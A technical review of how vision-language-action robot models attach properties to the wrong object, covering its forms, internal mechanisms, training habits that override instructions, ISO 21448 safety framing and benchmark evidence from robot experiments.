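# Assuring vision-language-action robots against perceptual misbinding

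## What misbinding is and why it is not a fault

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Engineers use VLAs to run robot arms that fetch, sort and hand over objects on request, without writing a separate program for each task. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, reserves the term for systems that generate control commands, which excludes models that only choose from a set of predefined skills. Misbinding is an error that a VLA can make even when all its parts are working. The VLA registers every object and every property in the scene correctly but attaches a property to the wrong object.

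For example, a robot arm at a kitchen counter might have two identical white mugs side by side in front of it. The left one is empty, the right one holds near-boiling water, and the camera looks down steeply enough to show the inside of both. A person at the counter asks for the empty mug, but the arm picks up the full one and holds it out. The empty mug is the target object, which is the object the instruction refers to. The full mug is a distractor, another object in the scene that the model could mistake for the target.

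Engineers call the trained model a policy when describing how it chooses the robot's next movements. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) gives the usual formula, a_t = π(o_t, l). At step t, the policy π turns the current observation o_t (camera images, often joint positions as well) and the instruction l into an action a_t, such as a set of joint velocities. The instruction stays fixed for the whole task while the observation changes. The formula has no term for the mug the robot has chosen. That choice exists only inside the network and in the resulting motion.

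To take the correct mug, the arm needs both grounding and binding. Grounding links the words of the instruction to the right objects and places in the scene, here "the empty mug" to the mug on the left. Binding represents which property belongs to which object, here that the left mug is empty and the right one is full. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) illustrates binding with two pictures, one of a red square and a blue circle, the other of a blue square and a red circle. The list of features is the same for both pictures.

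*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) quantifies this. Let F be the features that occur in a scene, O the objects that occur (an object being a combination of features), and Z the network's internal representation. Then I(O; Z | F) is the information that Z carries about the objects beyond what the features alone explain. If the left mug on the counter is empty and the right one is full, F contains mug, left, right, empty and full. Pouring the water from the right mug into the left one changes O but not F. A network with I(O; Z | F) near zero could represent that one mug is empty and one is full without representing which is which. Psychologists call the human version of this error an illusory conjunction.

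### Misbinding and its look-alikes

Misbinding can be recognised by tracing where the wrong property came from. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely for a group of objects of the same class, e_1 to e_n, each with an attribute a_i. When the model answers a question about object e_t incorrectly, the error is a misbinding if the answer equals a_j for some other object e_j in the group, and a hallucination if it matches no object in the group. The kitchen arm's errors can be classified in the same way.

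| Error | Where the property came from | On the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Misbinding | Another object in the scene | The model treats the full mug as empty; the emptiness belongs to its neighbour |
| Hallucination | No object in the scene | The model treats the full mug as having a lid, and nothing on the counter has one |
| Recognition error | A misreading of the right object | The model takes clear, still water for the dry bottom of a mug |
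| Control failure | No property is wrong | The arm goes to the empty mug and drops it |

Xu and colleagues asked seven vision-language models 9,580 questions about 524 images. The models answer in text and do not control robots. A typical question asks for the colour of the leftmost car in a row. The misbinding rate, the share of all trials in which a model uses a property or identity that belongs to another object, averaged 19.84% for the five open models and 7.55% for the two commercial ones. In six of the seven models, misbinding was more common than hallucination. The benchmark covers only colours, and rates for other properties, such as "empty" or "hot", could differ.

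Good scores on hallucination tests are little evidence of good binding. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) compared the two on 200 images. A model's accuracy on questions about positions, colours, counts and roles had almost no correlation (about −0.05) with how often it erred about whether an object was present. The measurement is noisy because there were few questions per image, but it rules out even a moderate link.

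Recognition errors are harder to distinguish from misbinding. *APT* (2026) reports a clear case of a recognition error, in which π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, confused a grape with an eggplant where their colours overlapped. The mugs on the counter are a less clear case. If the model misreads the full mug as empty, the definition above would count that as a misbinding, because the mug next to it happens to be empty. Removing the empty mug helps to tell the two kinds of error apart, because an error that depends on that mug should then disappear.

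Xu and colleagues did something similar when they cropped their images to the target object and reworded the questions to fit. The misbinding rate fell from 34.33% to 15.21% for the open model LLaVA-1.5, so competition from neighbouring objects probably explains more than half of that model's misbinding. The rate rose slightly for the two commercial models. Some of what the benchmark counts as misbinding in those models may be misreading, although cropping also changes the image's scale and removes context.

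Control failures are the easiest to tell apart from misbinding, at least when someone watches the arm. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), the system isolates the right object, but the object then slips from the gripper. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) score reaching a distractor as a grounding error and reaching the target but failing to lift it as a control problem.

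### Four forms

The two mugs show the first form of misbinding, in which a property is assigned to the wrong object. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tests for a similar but harmless error on a real arm. An upright and an upside-down white cup stand in the same scene, and the arm is told to take the upside-down one. Across 150 such trials with three VLAs, using combinations of object and state that the training instructions had left out, the arm failed 77 times. In 75 of those failures, it took the right kind of object in the wrong state.

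A robot can also attach a phrase to the wrong object. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a robot told to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box. An object detector found the bowls correctly, but the vision-language model selected the bowl next to the ramekin, and the controller grasped that bowl without trouble. The kitchen arm would make the same error if it were told to pick up "the mug next to the kettle" and picked up the mug next to the toaster.

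In the third form, the model identifies the right objects but swaps their roles in a relation. Chodavarapu's example is the statement "the pants are wearing the man". A robot arm with this problem, told to put the empty mug to the left of the full one, would put it to the right. The evidence for this form is weaker than it looks, because the models in Chodavarapu's study could answer 66 to 95% of such questions from the text alone, with a grey image in place of the photograph.

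In the fourth form, the model loses track of which object is which over time. For example, somebody slides the mugs past each other while the arm is moving, and the model still assigns "empty" to the old position. *ActionLens* (2026) measured something similar in videos with more than one person. Each question about one person's action had three wrong options, one of which was the other person's action, so guessing would produce a third of all errors on that option. It accounted for 53.4% of VideoLLaMA3-7B's errors and 45.0% of those of the more accurate Qwen3.5-27B.

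### Why the movement does not show which error occurred

Suppose the arm is told to pick up the empty mug and picks up the full one. The motion would be the same whether it attached "empty" to the wrong mug, ignored the word and took whichever mug was easier to reach, or went to the spot where the empty mug always stood during training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, show how far a robot's motion can diverge from what its network represents. In simulation, they swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. With five of the six VLAs, it almost always closed where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes. Yet its attention (the weight the network gives each image patch when it processes a word) did follow the object. When the network processed the object's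 name, the new position received 6.4 times the average attention for the image.

Attention alone would be weak evidence, so Zhang and colleagues also cut connections inside the network. Under a stricter count, the intact π0.5 reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the route by which the instruction acts through the image reduced that to 0, while blocking the direct route from the instruction to the action raised it to 64. The model had located the object, but a habit tied to the instruction's wording usually overrode the result. A kitchen arm of this kind could correctly represent which mug is empty and still grasp the hot one.

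To test whether clumsy grasping explains the failures, Spa-Bench keeps the scene and the required motion the same but names the object directly in the instruction instead of describing it. With this change, success across the six task types rose from 41.7–60.8% to 81.7–89.2%, so clumsy grasping cannot account for most of the gap. But this does not show that the failures with the cups were misbindings. The policies succeeded in about half of those trials, which is roughly what a policy would score if it found the two cups and ignored the word for their state. The same three policies also moved in every trial where no object was in the requested state, which also suggests that they ignored that word.

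A correct movement is also ambiguous, because the robot may not have followed the instruction. Zhao and colleagues note that when a scene contains only one plausible target, a policy can succeed without using the instruction. With two mugs on the counter, an arm that picks one at random is right half the time. The cause of the movement makes no difference to the person waiting for the mug, but a developer needs to know it to repair the robot.

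### A broken camera and a wrong binding

A fault is a defect or breakdown that makes a part depart from its specification. FAME's *Fault* (2025), a glossary entry based on the car-safety standard ISO 26262, defines it as an abnormal hardware or software condition that can cause a failure. A camera that goes black or freezes is a clear example.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 with black and frozen camera images on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in ten out of ten trials with good images, nine when the scene camera was black, five when the scene camera was frozen, and none when the wrist camera was black or frozen. The other camera and the joint sensors can partly make up for a lost view, though two of the nine successes involved contact with something other than the block.

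Simple checks can detect faults of this sort. An all-black frame has no variation in its pixels, and a frozen stream repeats the same image while the joint readings show movement. A second camera helps because it is unlikely to fail at the same time.

None of this works on a wrong binding. The images are sharp and current, the processor runs its program correctly, and every self-test passes. Engineers rate self-tests by diagnostic coverage, which Arteris' *The Top 35 ISO 26262 acronyms and abbreviations* defines as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the tests detect. A robot with 100% coverage could still hand over the hot mug every morning, because no hardware has failed. A second camera supplies another accurate picture of the same two mugs, and it can add a conflict. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025),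 the system sometimes locked onto the target in one view and a distractor in another. A backup computer running the same model is liable to repeat the error.

A backup model of a different make is a better check, but its errors are not independent of the first model's. In all seven models that Xu and colleagues tested, between 77 and 85% of the misbindings took the property from an object next to the target. Random picks among the other objects would land on a neighbour roughly 60% of the time, because most of the groups had only three members. The models therefore share a bias towards neighbouring objects, though it is weaker than it appears from the raw percentages, and two models with this bias will sometimes pick the same wrong mug.

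A weakness of this kind is called a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour although nothing is broken. The term comes from ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), which was written for road vehicles and whose legal standing for robots is a separate matter. Both kinds of insufficiency can arise with the mugs on the counter. If nobody specified what the arm should do when two mugs look alike, the specification has a gap. If the specification is complete but the model still mixes up the mugs in some trials, its performance is insufficient.

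A model that hands over the wrong mug could be called faulty because it has departed from its specification. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, meaning faults of design. It handles them separately for a practical reason, which is that the measures in ISO 26262 are designed to find deviations from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, whereas here the function itself is in doubt. The same reasoning applies to VLAs. There is no broken part to replace or faulty line of code to correct, so the work consists of finding the scenes in which the model goes wrong.

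### From two mugs to a scald

ISO 21448 connects such scenes to injuries through a chain of causes. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives the example of a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. This does no harm on a straight road, but on a bend with a slower car ahead, the radar detects that car late, the brakes come on late and the cars collide. The chain for the kitchen arm is as follows.

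1. The triggering condition is the combination of scene conditions that activates the insufficiency. Two identical mugs stand close together, one empty and one full, and the instruction tells them apart only by their contents.
2. The functional insufficiency is the model's limited ability to keep "empty" attached to the right one of two similar neighbours. It is there all day and has no effect while only one mug is on the counter.
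3. The erroneous output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency, is the assignment of "empty" to the full mug and the motion commands that follow from it.
4. The hazardous behaviour is what the whole robot then does: it lifts a mug of near-boiling water and carries it towards a person.
5. The hazardous event is that behaviour occurring where it can cause harm, with the person in reach and a hand held out. If the arm sets the same mug down in an empty room, step 4 has happened and step 5 has not.
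6. The harm is the scald. ISO treats a failure to bring the event under control as a contributing factor, and control is poor here, because someone who asked for an empty mug has little reason to grip it with care.

More than one insufficiency may have to coincide before anyone gets hurt. If the arm also had a temperature sensor in its gripper and a rule against handing over hot objects, the wrong binding would lead to a scald only if that safeguard was also insufficient.

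Deliberate attacks are outside this chain. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and for vehicles ISO refers attacks on security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. A label reading "empty" on the full mug is a possible triggering condition if a guest left it there absent-mindedly, but if someone put it there to make the robot burn a person, it is an attack, and defending against it is a security matter.

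## How a model comes to attach a property to the wrong object

Developers usually build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which answers only in text, and training it on recorded robot demonstrations. Either the original model or the robot training can cause the kitchen arm to reach for the wrong mug. The model may mix up the properties of similar objects, and the training may teach the policy a habit that overrides the instruction.

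### The binding problem

Neural networks represent what they process as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Consider a simple network that has one vector for each feature and represents a scene by adding up the vectors of the features in it:

- red = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- blue = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- square = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- circle = (0, 0, 0, 1)

A red square is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1), so a scene with both has the code (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue square is (0, 1, 1, 0) and a red circle is (1, 0, 0, 1), and these also add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). Because the two sums are identical, no later part of the network can recover which scene it was. Likewise, the two mugs on the counter have the same summed code whichever of them is full.

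A network could avoid this by reserving a separate number for each combination, such as "red square". This is a conjunctive code, whereas the code above is compositional because it reuses the same features for every object. Conjunctive codes grow much faster as properties are added. The test images in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* use eight colours and eight shapes, which take 16 numbers in a compositional code and 64 in a conjunctive one. A third property with eight values would raise these to 24 and 512. A network with a conjunctive code would also have to learn each combination separately, while a compositional code lets it recognise a purple mug after seeing other purple things and other mugs. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, argue that binding errors are the downside of this flexibility, because objects that share a code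 can interfere with one another.

Campbell and colleagues recount that people make the same errors when they have to answer quickly or their attention is overloaded. Shown a green square and a red circle, for example, they may report a red square. The psychologist Anne Treisman explained these errors, called illusory conjunctions, with her feature integration theory. As Chodavarapu summarises it, attention selects one location at a time and combines all the features found there. In the vector example, attending to the red square alone gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which can only describe a red square.

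Attending to objects one by one takes time. People find a green circle among red circles at once, however many red circles there are. But finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts takes longer with each added distractor, because no single feature marks the target. Chodavarapu notes that vision-language models process all parts of an image in parallel and have no explicit step that selects a location.

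### What happens inside vision-language models

*When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration of misbinding in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. The study placed two fruits or vegetables side by side in each of 494 images and had CLIP choose the colour of one of them from five options. CLIP was almost always right when an image contained a single object, but it did worse than chance when there were two. About 80% of the time, it gave the colour of the other object, such as purple for a lemon next to an eggplant.

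The summed code explains only part of this, because it would make CLIP equally likely to choose either colour. Yamada and colleagues attribute the rest to learned associations. The word "lemon" already implies yellow, so a caption with "lemon" and "purple" covers more of the picture than one with "lemon" and "yellow". When the team repeated the test with unnaturally coloured produce, such as a red lemon, CLIP chose between the two colours almost at random.

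CLIP compares the caption with a single vector that summarises the whole image, and such a summary loses much of the information about which property belongs to which object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* measures how much of this binding information a trained decoder can extract from DINOv2, a widely used image network. The decoder extracted 48.5% of it from the summary vector and 92.2% from the full set of vectors for the individual image patches. Current vision-language models generally work from the patch vectors, so they have most of the binding information they need. However, as the paper acknowledges, a model may not use information that a decoder can extract.

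Campbell and colleagues found that models with access to the patches still had trouble with the search tasks described above. They tested four commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. When no distractor shared the target's colour, accuracy was perfect even with 50 distractors. When some distractors shared its colour and others shared its shape, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially with more.

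In a further test, the models described scenes with different numbers of "feature triplets". A triplet is three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model shown these objects may wrongly report a yellow X. Similarly, a model shown an empty mug, a full mug and a full glass might report an empty glass. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets. These models are long out of date and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but later studies of open models have found a likely mechanism for such errors.

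*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell et al., 2026) examined how Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, encodes objects internally. The researchers showed the model one coloured letter at a time, in 16 combinations of colour and shape, and measured how similar its internal vectors were for each pair of combinations. In a compositional code, the vector for a red T should be somewhat similar to the vector for a red L, because the letters share a colour. In a conjunctive code, it should be no more similar to the vector for a red L than to the one for a blue H. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

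A purely compositional code would also produce the second figure, so it is not by itself evidence of a mixed code. If one shared feature counts as half similarity, the two ideal patterns correlate at about 0.63, because both give identical objects full similarity. The order was the same in two other models, LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma-3 (0.62 against 0.46), though Gemma-3 fits neither pattern well.

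Shared codes cause no interference when there is only one object, so Haputhanthri and colleagues also measured attention in scenes with one target and 49 distractors. Qwen2.5-VL gave more attention to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither. This is a correlation, but one would expect it if shared features cause the interference. After the model was trained to point to objects one by one, it attended much less to the distractors.

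If features are shared, something else has to record which ones belong together. Assouel and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL, an earlier version of the model, uses position for this. They gave the model a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that omitted one, then traced how it completed the caption. In the middle layers of the network, a group of attention heads (units that move information between words and image patches) computed the position of the omitted object. In the following layers, other heads used this position as an index to retrieve the object's colour and shape from the patches there.

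Assouel and colleagues then altered the index. Each image patch has a key, the vector that the network compares with a word to set the attention between them. The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions, added it to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other, without changing the image or any feature in it. When asked for the colour of the first object, the model now gave the colour of the second. The intervention induced this misbinding with a success rate of 93 to 99%, depending on the positions.

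The index also weakens without tampering when objects share features. In a three-by-three grid of shapes, the model named the missing object correctly 99% of the time when all the objects looked distinct, but only 89% of the time when they shared colours and shapes. In a four-by-four grid, accuracy fell from 79% to 59%. When Assouel and colleagues replaced the weak index with an average index from the scenes with distinct objects, accuracy recovered to 94% in the smaller grid and 70% in the larger one. So a poor index accounts for roughly half of the loss, and the cause of the other half is unknown. They could not explain why the index degrades.

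Two identical mugs are a hard case for such a mechanism because they differ only in position and contents. However, the studies used colours and simple shapes, and nobody has shown that "empty" behaves the same way. Evidence that a VLA uses a similar mechanism is indirect. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Swann and colleagues on π0.5, in which the vectors of the image patches carried the location of the requested object. Transplanting these vectors from a run with a different instruction could redirect the arm to the object requested in that run.

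### What robot training adds

The second stage of training creates a different problem. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe it with Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

The left side is the probability that the policy takes action a, given the observation o and the instruction l. The first factor on the right is how likely the action is given the image alone, which amounts to habit. The second is how well the instruction fits that action in that scene. Networks do not compute the two factors separately, so the formula is only a way of thinking about the policy.

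Suppose that in 95% of the kitchen arm's demonstrations, the mug to be handed over stood on the right. Based on the image alone, the odds then favour the right-hand mug by 19 to 1. Now the arm is asked for the empty mug, which is on the left, while a hot mug is on the right. The model's reading of the instruction favours the left-hand mug by 9 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 19 to 9 for the right-hand mug, so the arm picks up the hot mug about two times in three. The instruction would have to favour the left-hand mug by more than 19 to 1 for the arm to choose correctly most of the time.

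Robot datasets encourage policies to rely on the image more than the instruction. A demonstration contains hundreds of camera images and movements but only one instruction, so, as *APT* points out, the data vary far more in images and actions than in language. Fang and colleagues add that a scene usually allows many tasks, but developers record demonstrations for only a few of them. If each scene has only one task, the image determines the instruction. Formally, I(a; l | o) ≤ H(l | o), where a is the action, l the instruction and o the image. The instruction can add no more information about the action than the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. When that uncertainty is zero, a policy can match its training data perfectly without using the instruction.

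*LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

Fang and colleagues ran a similar test on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that researchers often use to train and compare VLAs. They gave an empty instruction to three VLAs that had been trained on these tasks with instructions. They then built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, which pairs the familiar scenes with instructions for other tasks that are possible in them, such as picking up an object that was only in the background during training. For each trial, they recorded whether the gripper touched the instructed object and whether it touched the habitual one, the object of the original task, so some trials count towards both.

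| Model | Success on original tasks | Same tasks, no instruction | New instruction: touched instructed object | New instruction: touched habitual object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 30.8% | 65.6% |

Results on LIBERO-Goal, one group of LIBERO tasks, support the explanation that there are too few tasks per scene. All LIBERO-Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so a model cannot tell from the image which one is meant. Without an instruction, the success rate was only 3.4 to 10.2%.

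The figures for π0 show that a policy can depend on the instruction without following it. π0 lost most of its success without an instruction, but when Fang and colleagues asked it for a different object in the benchmark's object tasks, it touched that object in only 6.0% of trials. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) reports a similar pattern in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. Both reacted strongly to an empty instruction but comparatively little to one that named an object missing from the scene. A policy's success rate without an instruction is therefore a poor measure of how well it follows instructions.

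The models had never practised LIBERO-CF's new instructions in these scenes, which might make the benchmark unfair. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the habitual object from the benchmark's spatial tasks and left the instructions unchanged. Contact with the instructed object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% on average, and task success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The models could follow many of these instructions, but the habitual object distracted them. Other causes must explain the remaining third of trials, in which the models still did not touch the instructed object.

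### Telling a wrong binding from an overridden instruction

The experiment with the missing object does not separate habit from wrong binding as causes of error. Removing the habitual object takes away the target of the habit, but also a distractor whose properties the model might have confused with those of the correct object. In the formula, habit affects P(a | o) and wrong binding affects P(l | a, o), and either can raise the product for the hot mug.

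Weak binding and habit also make each other worse. If the model binds "empty" only weakly, the instruction fits both mugs about equally well, so it hardly affects the choice, and even a mild habit is enough to determine which mug the model picks. An error that looks like pure habit can therefore be partly caused by weak binding.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object in it. Across four policies in simulation, the robot still went towards the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials, and towards the newly named one in only 0.5 to 13.0%. On real arms, π0.5 went towards the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. Yet simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal vectors could identify the newly named object with high accuracy, which shows that the networks had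 encoded the new name even though it did not control the arm.

This rules out the possibility that the policy ignored the instruction, but it does not prove that the policy had found the right object. A network can process the word "butter" without linking it to the butter on the table, and Jiang and colleagues found cases in which attention from the object's name stayed on the original object. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traces how visual cues and the instruction compete across the network's layers. Visual cues associated with a familiar task pushed the developing action towards that task in the early layers, and models differed in whether later layers brought it back in line with the instruction.

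The habit can take two forms. Zhang and colleagues changed which object the instruction named in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two other VLAs reached for the location used in the scene's original task, regardless of the instruction. π0, a variant of it and usually π0.5 reached for the place where the newly named object had stood in training, even though something else was there. A kitchen arm with the first habit would reach for the same spot at every request, while one with the second would respond to a request for the empty mug by reaching for the place where that mug used to be.

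Several observations can help to tell habit from wrong binding:

| Observation | Suggests a wrong binding | Suggests an overridden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Where the arm goes when it errs | To objects that share properties with the target, even if training did not favour them | To the object or place that training favoured |
| Someone pours the water into the other mug and leaves both where they are | The arm's choice depends on the contents, so it may switch mugs and be wrong both times | The arm takes the same mug both times |
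| Where attention from the instruction's words goes | To the distractor | To the target, while the arm goes elsewhere |
| Blocking the direct route from instruction to action inside the network | Little or no improvement | More correct reaches, if the habit depends on the instruction |

None of these is decisive alone, and the last two require access to the model's internals. Blocking the direct route made π0.5 reach correctly more often in scenes where the object had been moved, but π0 made no correct reaches with the route blocked, and its attention did not follow the moved object either. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the route blocked, so ordinary tests would not have revealed that this route causes errors.

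Two experiments by Fang and colleagues on a real arm show how the first observation works. In one, the researchers placed three identical white cups in a row, having trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. The arm went for the middle cup in eight of ten trials when told to take the left one, and in seven when told to take the right one. Habit explains these errors better than confusion between neighbouring cups. The middle cup is next to both of the others, so such confusion could also produce the errors, but it should sometimes send the arm to an outer cup when the instruction is to take the middle one. The arm went for the middle cup in all ten of those trials.

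In the other experiment, there were three identical cans of corn, one on the table, one on a plate and one in a bowl. There were 20 demonstrations of taking the can on the table and one of taking each of the others. When told to take the can in the bowl, the arm went for the one on the plate in five of ten trials and never for the one on the table. A habit of taking the can on the table therefore cannot explain these errors. The model may have attached "in the bowl" to the wrong can, or it may have mistaken the plate for a bowl, which would be a recognition error.

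A single model can err for different reasons with different objects. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 never reached a moved carton of milk in 50 episodes. When they strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct route, it reached the milk in 46 of 50. The same change did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce. When the model processed the sauce's name, it attended to the sauce little more than to other objects, so suppressing the direct route left the arm with no reliable target.

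## What documented robot failures show

The most controlled evidence on whether real robots misbind comes from Spa-Bench, the benchmark with the upright and upside-down cups. Tien-Smith and colleagues trained five VLAs on the same 1,200 demonstrations and ran them 2,892 times on a small tabletop arm. Three of the models (π0.5, MolmoAct2 and a version of GR00T N1.7) each completed the full 900 trials. The other two succeeded in only 25 of 120 trials and 0 of 72 on tasks they had practised, so their failures in harder trials would have been uninformative.

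### Familiar words and objects in new pairings

Tien-Smith and colleagues kept the objects, words and movements familiar and withheld only certain pairings of word and object from the training instructions, because if all three are new, nobody can tell which one caused a failure. The cup task has four states (open, closed, upright and upside-down) and four kinds of object, and the training instructions covered 12 of the 16 pairings. The models learned to pick out an upside-down striped cup. They also practised lifting an upside-down white cup, but the instruction for that was only "Move a white cup into the bowl". A kitchen arm would face the same difficulty if its training covered empty glasses and full mugs but no instruction had asked for an empty mug.

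Across six tasks, the three models succeeded in 67.5–73.3% of trials with trained pairings and 40.7–52.0% of trials with withheld ones. The counting task, in which the arm has to leave a given number of objects in a bowl, exaggerates this drop. All three models failed all 150 of its trials with withheld pairings, but in 148 of them the arm did not move, so it cannot have picked a wrong object. Without this task, success fell from 69–76% to 49–62%.

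The table combines the three models' results. The last column covers the withheld scenes that the researchers repeated with direct instructions, such as "Move the crushed Coke can into the bowl".

| Task | Form of misbinding it could show | Trained pairings | Withheld pairings | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ("the closed white cup") | Property on the wrong object | 85% | 49% | 95% |
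| Size ("the smallest object") | Property on the wrong object | 88% | 59% | 98% |
| Reference ("the sharpener furthest from the yellow pen") | Phrase on the wrong object | 72% | 53% | 70% |
| Place in a row ("third from the left") | Phrase on the wrong object | 43% | 47% | 93% |
| Placement ("the pen to the left of the block") | Swapped roles in a relation | 72% | 67% | 87% |
| Counting ("leave exactly two objects") | None | 58% | 0% | 65% |

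Direct instructions raised success across the six tasks combined, but the comparison is less conclusive for individual tasks. In the reference task, the models succeeded in only 70% of trials even when the instruction named the object, so poor grasping or recognition probably explains many of the failures when the instruction described the object instead. In the cup task, the direct instruction named only the kind of object. The 95% success rate shows that the arm can lift a cup in such a scene, but the models may not have had to find a particular cup.

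Withholding a pairing had little effect on success in tasks involving placement or position in a row. Apart from counting, success fell most when the model had to attach a property to an object, by 36 percentage points for states and 29 for sizes. Either trouble with binding or a habit learned in training would produce this pattern.

The cup results suggest that the failures were partly due to habit. The models performed differently, although their combined success rate of about half would suggest that they ignored the word for the state. MolmoAct2 was right in 38 of 50 trials, so it probably made some use of the word. π0.5 was right in 18 and GR00T N1.7 in 17, and together these are fewer than random choices between two cups would be likely to produce.

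The training data may explain this result. Whenever a training instruction mentioned the state of a white cup, the correct cup was open, closed or upright. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 may therefore have learned to avoid upside-down white cups when the instruction mentioned a state, which would lead them to the wrong cup in the test. The outcome fits the first form of misbinding, in which a property is assigned to the wrong object, but the cause may be that this learned avoidance overrode the instruction.

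An experiment in *APT* shows how strong such preferences can be. Told to "Move any can to the bowl" with four cans on the table, a VLA trained in the usual single stage chose the red can 61% of the time and the black can 36%. If a kitchen arm has a similar preference for a hot mug, it will do worse than if it chose at random.

Failures in the other Spa-Bench tasks are harder to classify. In the row task, 74 of 79 failures were wrong choices of object. Every object in a row has a position, so any wrong choice looks like the model bound the phrase to the wrong object, even if it only miscounted. The models also did poorly on the rows they had trained on, which suggests that they never learned the task properly. A wrong choice in the size task could likewise come from misjudging a size.

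In the placement task, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 failed 39 times. In 32 of those failures, the arm went to the correct object but the result was wrong. If the pen ended up to the right of the block instead of the left, the model may have swapped the objects' roles. But this category also includes cases where the pen is on the correct side but more than three inches away.

Success also depended more on wording with descriptions than with direct instructions. Tien-Smith and colleagues rephrased the instructions for 60 scenes without changing their meaning. Success with descriptions fell by about 7 to 15 points, depending on the model, while success with direct instructions fell only for GR00T N1.7. An arm that usually gets "the empty mug" right may therefore do worse with "the mug with nothing in it", and a test that uses only one phrasing would miss this.

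### Requests that no object fits

If someone asks for the empty mug when both mugs on the counter are full, the robot arm should stay still. In Spa-Bench, it moved in every such trial. Tien-Smith and colleagues found that it also moved in all 60 trials that asked for a nonexistent place in the row, and in 57 of 60 trials in which no object matched a description such as "closest".

No object in these scenes has the requested property, so taking one is not misbinding. The models' behaviour is also unsurprising, because they had never seen a demonstration in which the correct response was to do nothing. It still matters in the kitchen, where a person who asks for an empty mug when there is none could receive a full one.

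The models could stay still in other tasks. In the placement task, they correctly left the objects alone in 75 to 95% of trials when the requested arrangement already existed. But when the objects were close together in the wrong arrangement, the models corrected it in only 5 to 15% of trials. They seem to have learned to do nothing whenever the two objects were near each other, without understanding the scene. An assessor who tested only the first situation would wrongly conclude that the robot can tell when the task is already done.

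### Wrong choices in laboratories and households

Robots in a simulated laboratory had even more trouble choosing the right object. *Labference* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two VLAs on a weighing task, in which a sample of unknown mass lies on a balance and the robot has to add one of four weights (10, 20, 50 or 100 g) to reach a target. After training on 180 demonstrations, π0.5 chose the right weight in 20% of 50 trials and GR00T N1.5 in 18%. Picking at random would succeed about 25% of the time.

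The robots often carried out the movements successfully but sometimes chose the wrong weight. In trials where the display read 170 g and the target was 180 g, the robot needed to add 10 g, but π0.5 added the 100 g weight and GR00T N1.5 added the 50 g weight. The models may have attached the label "10 g" to the wrong weight, which would be misbinding, or they may have misread the display or miscalculated the difference. *Labference* does not separate these errors, but it does report that the policies tended to choose the same weight when the required mass changed, which suggests habit. A system controlled by a GPT model chose correctly in all ten of its trials and completed eight, although it needed about 30 minutes of computing per trial.

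A different *Labference* task is designed to test the fourth form, in which the model loses track of which object is which. The robot puts a tube in a rack, the rack moves while the cameras cannot see it, and the robot must then retrieve the same tube from four that look identical. The robot could grasp a neighbouring tube successfully and still have the wrong sample. The researchers have not yet published results for this task.

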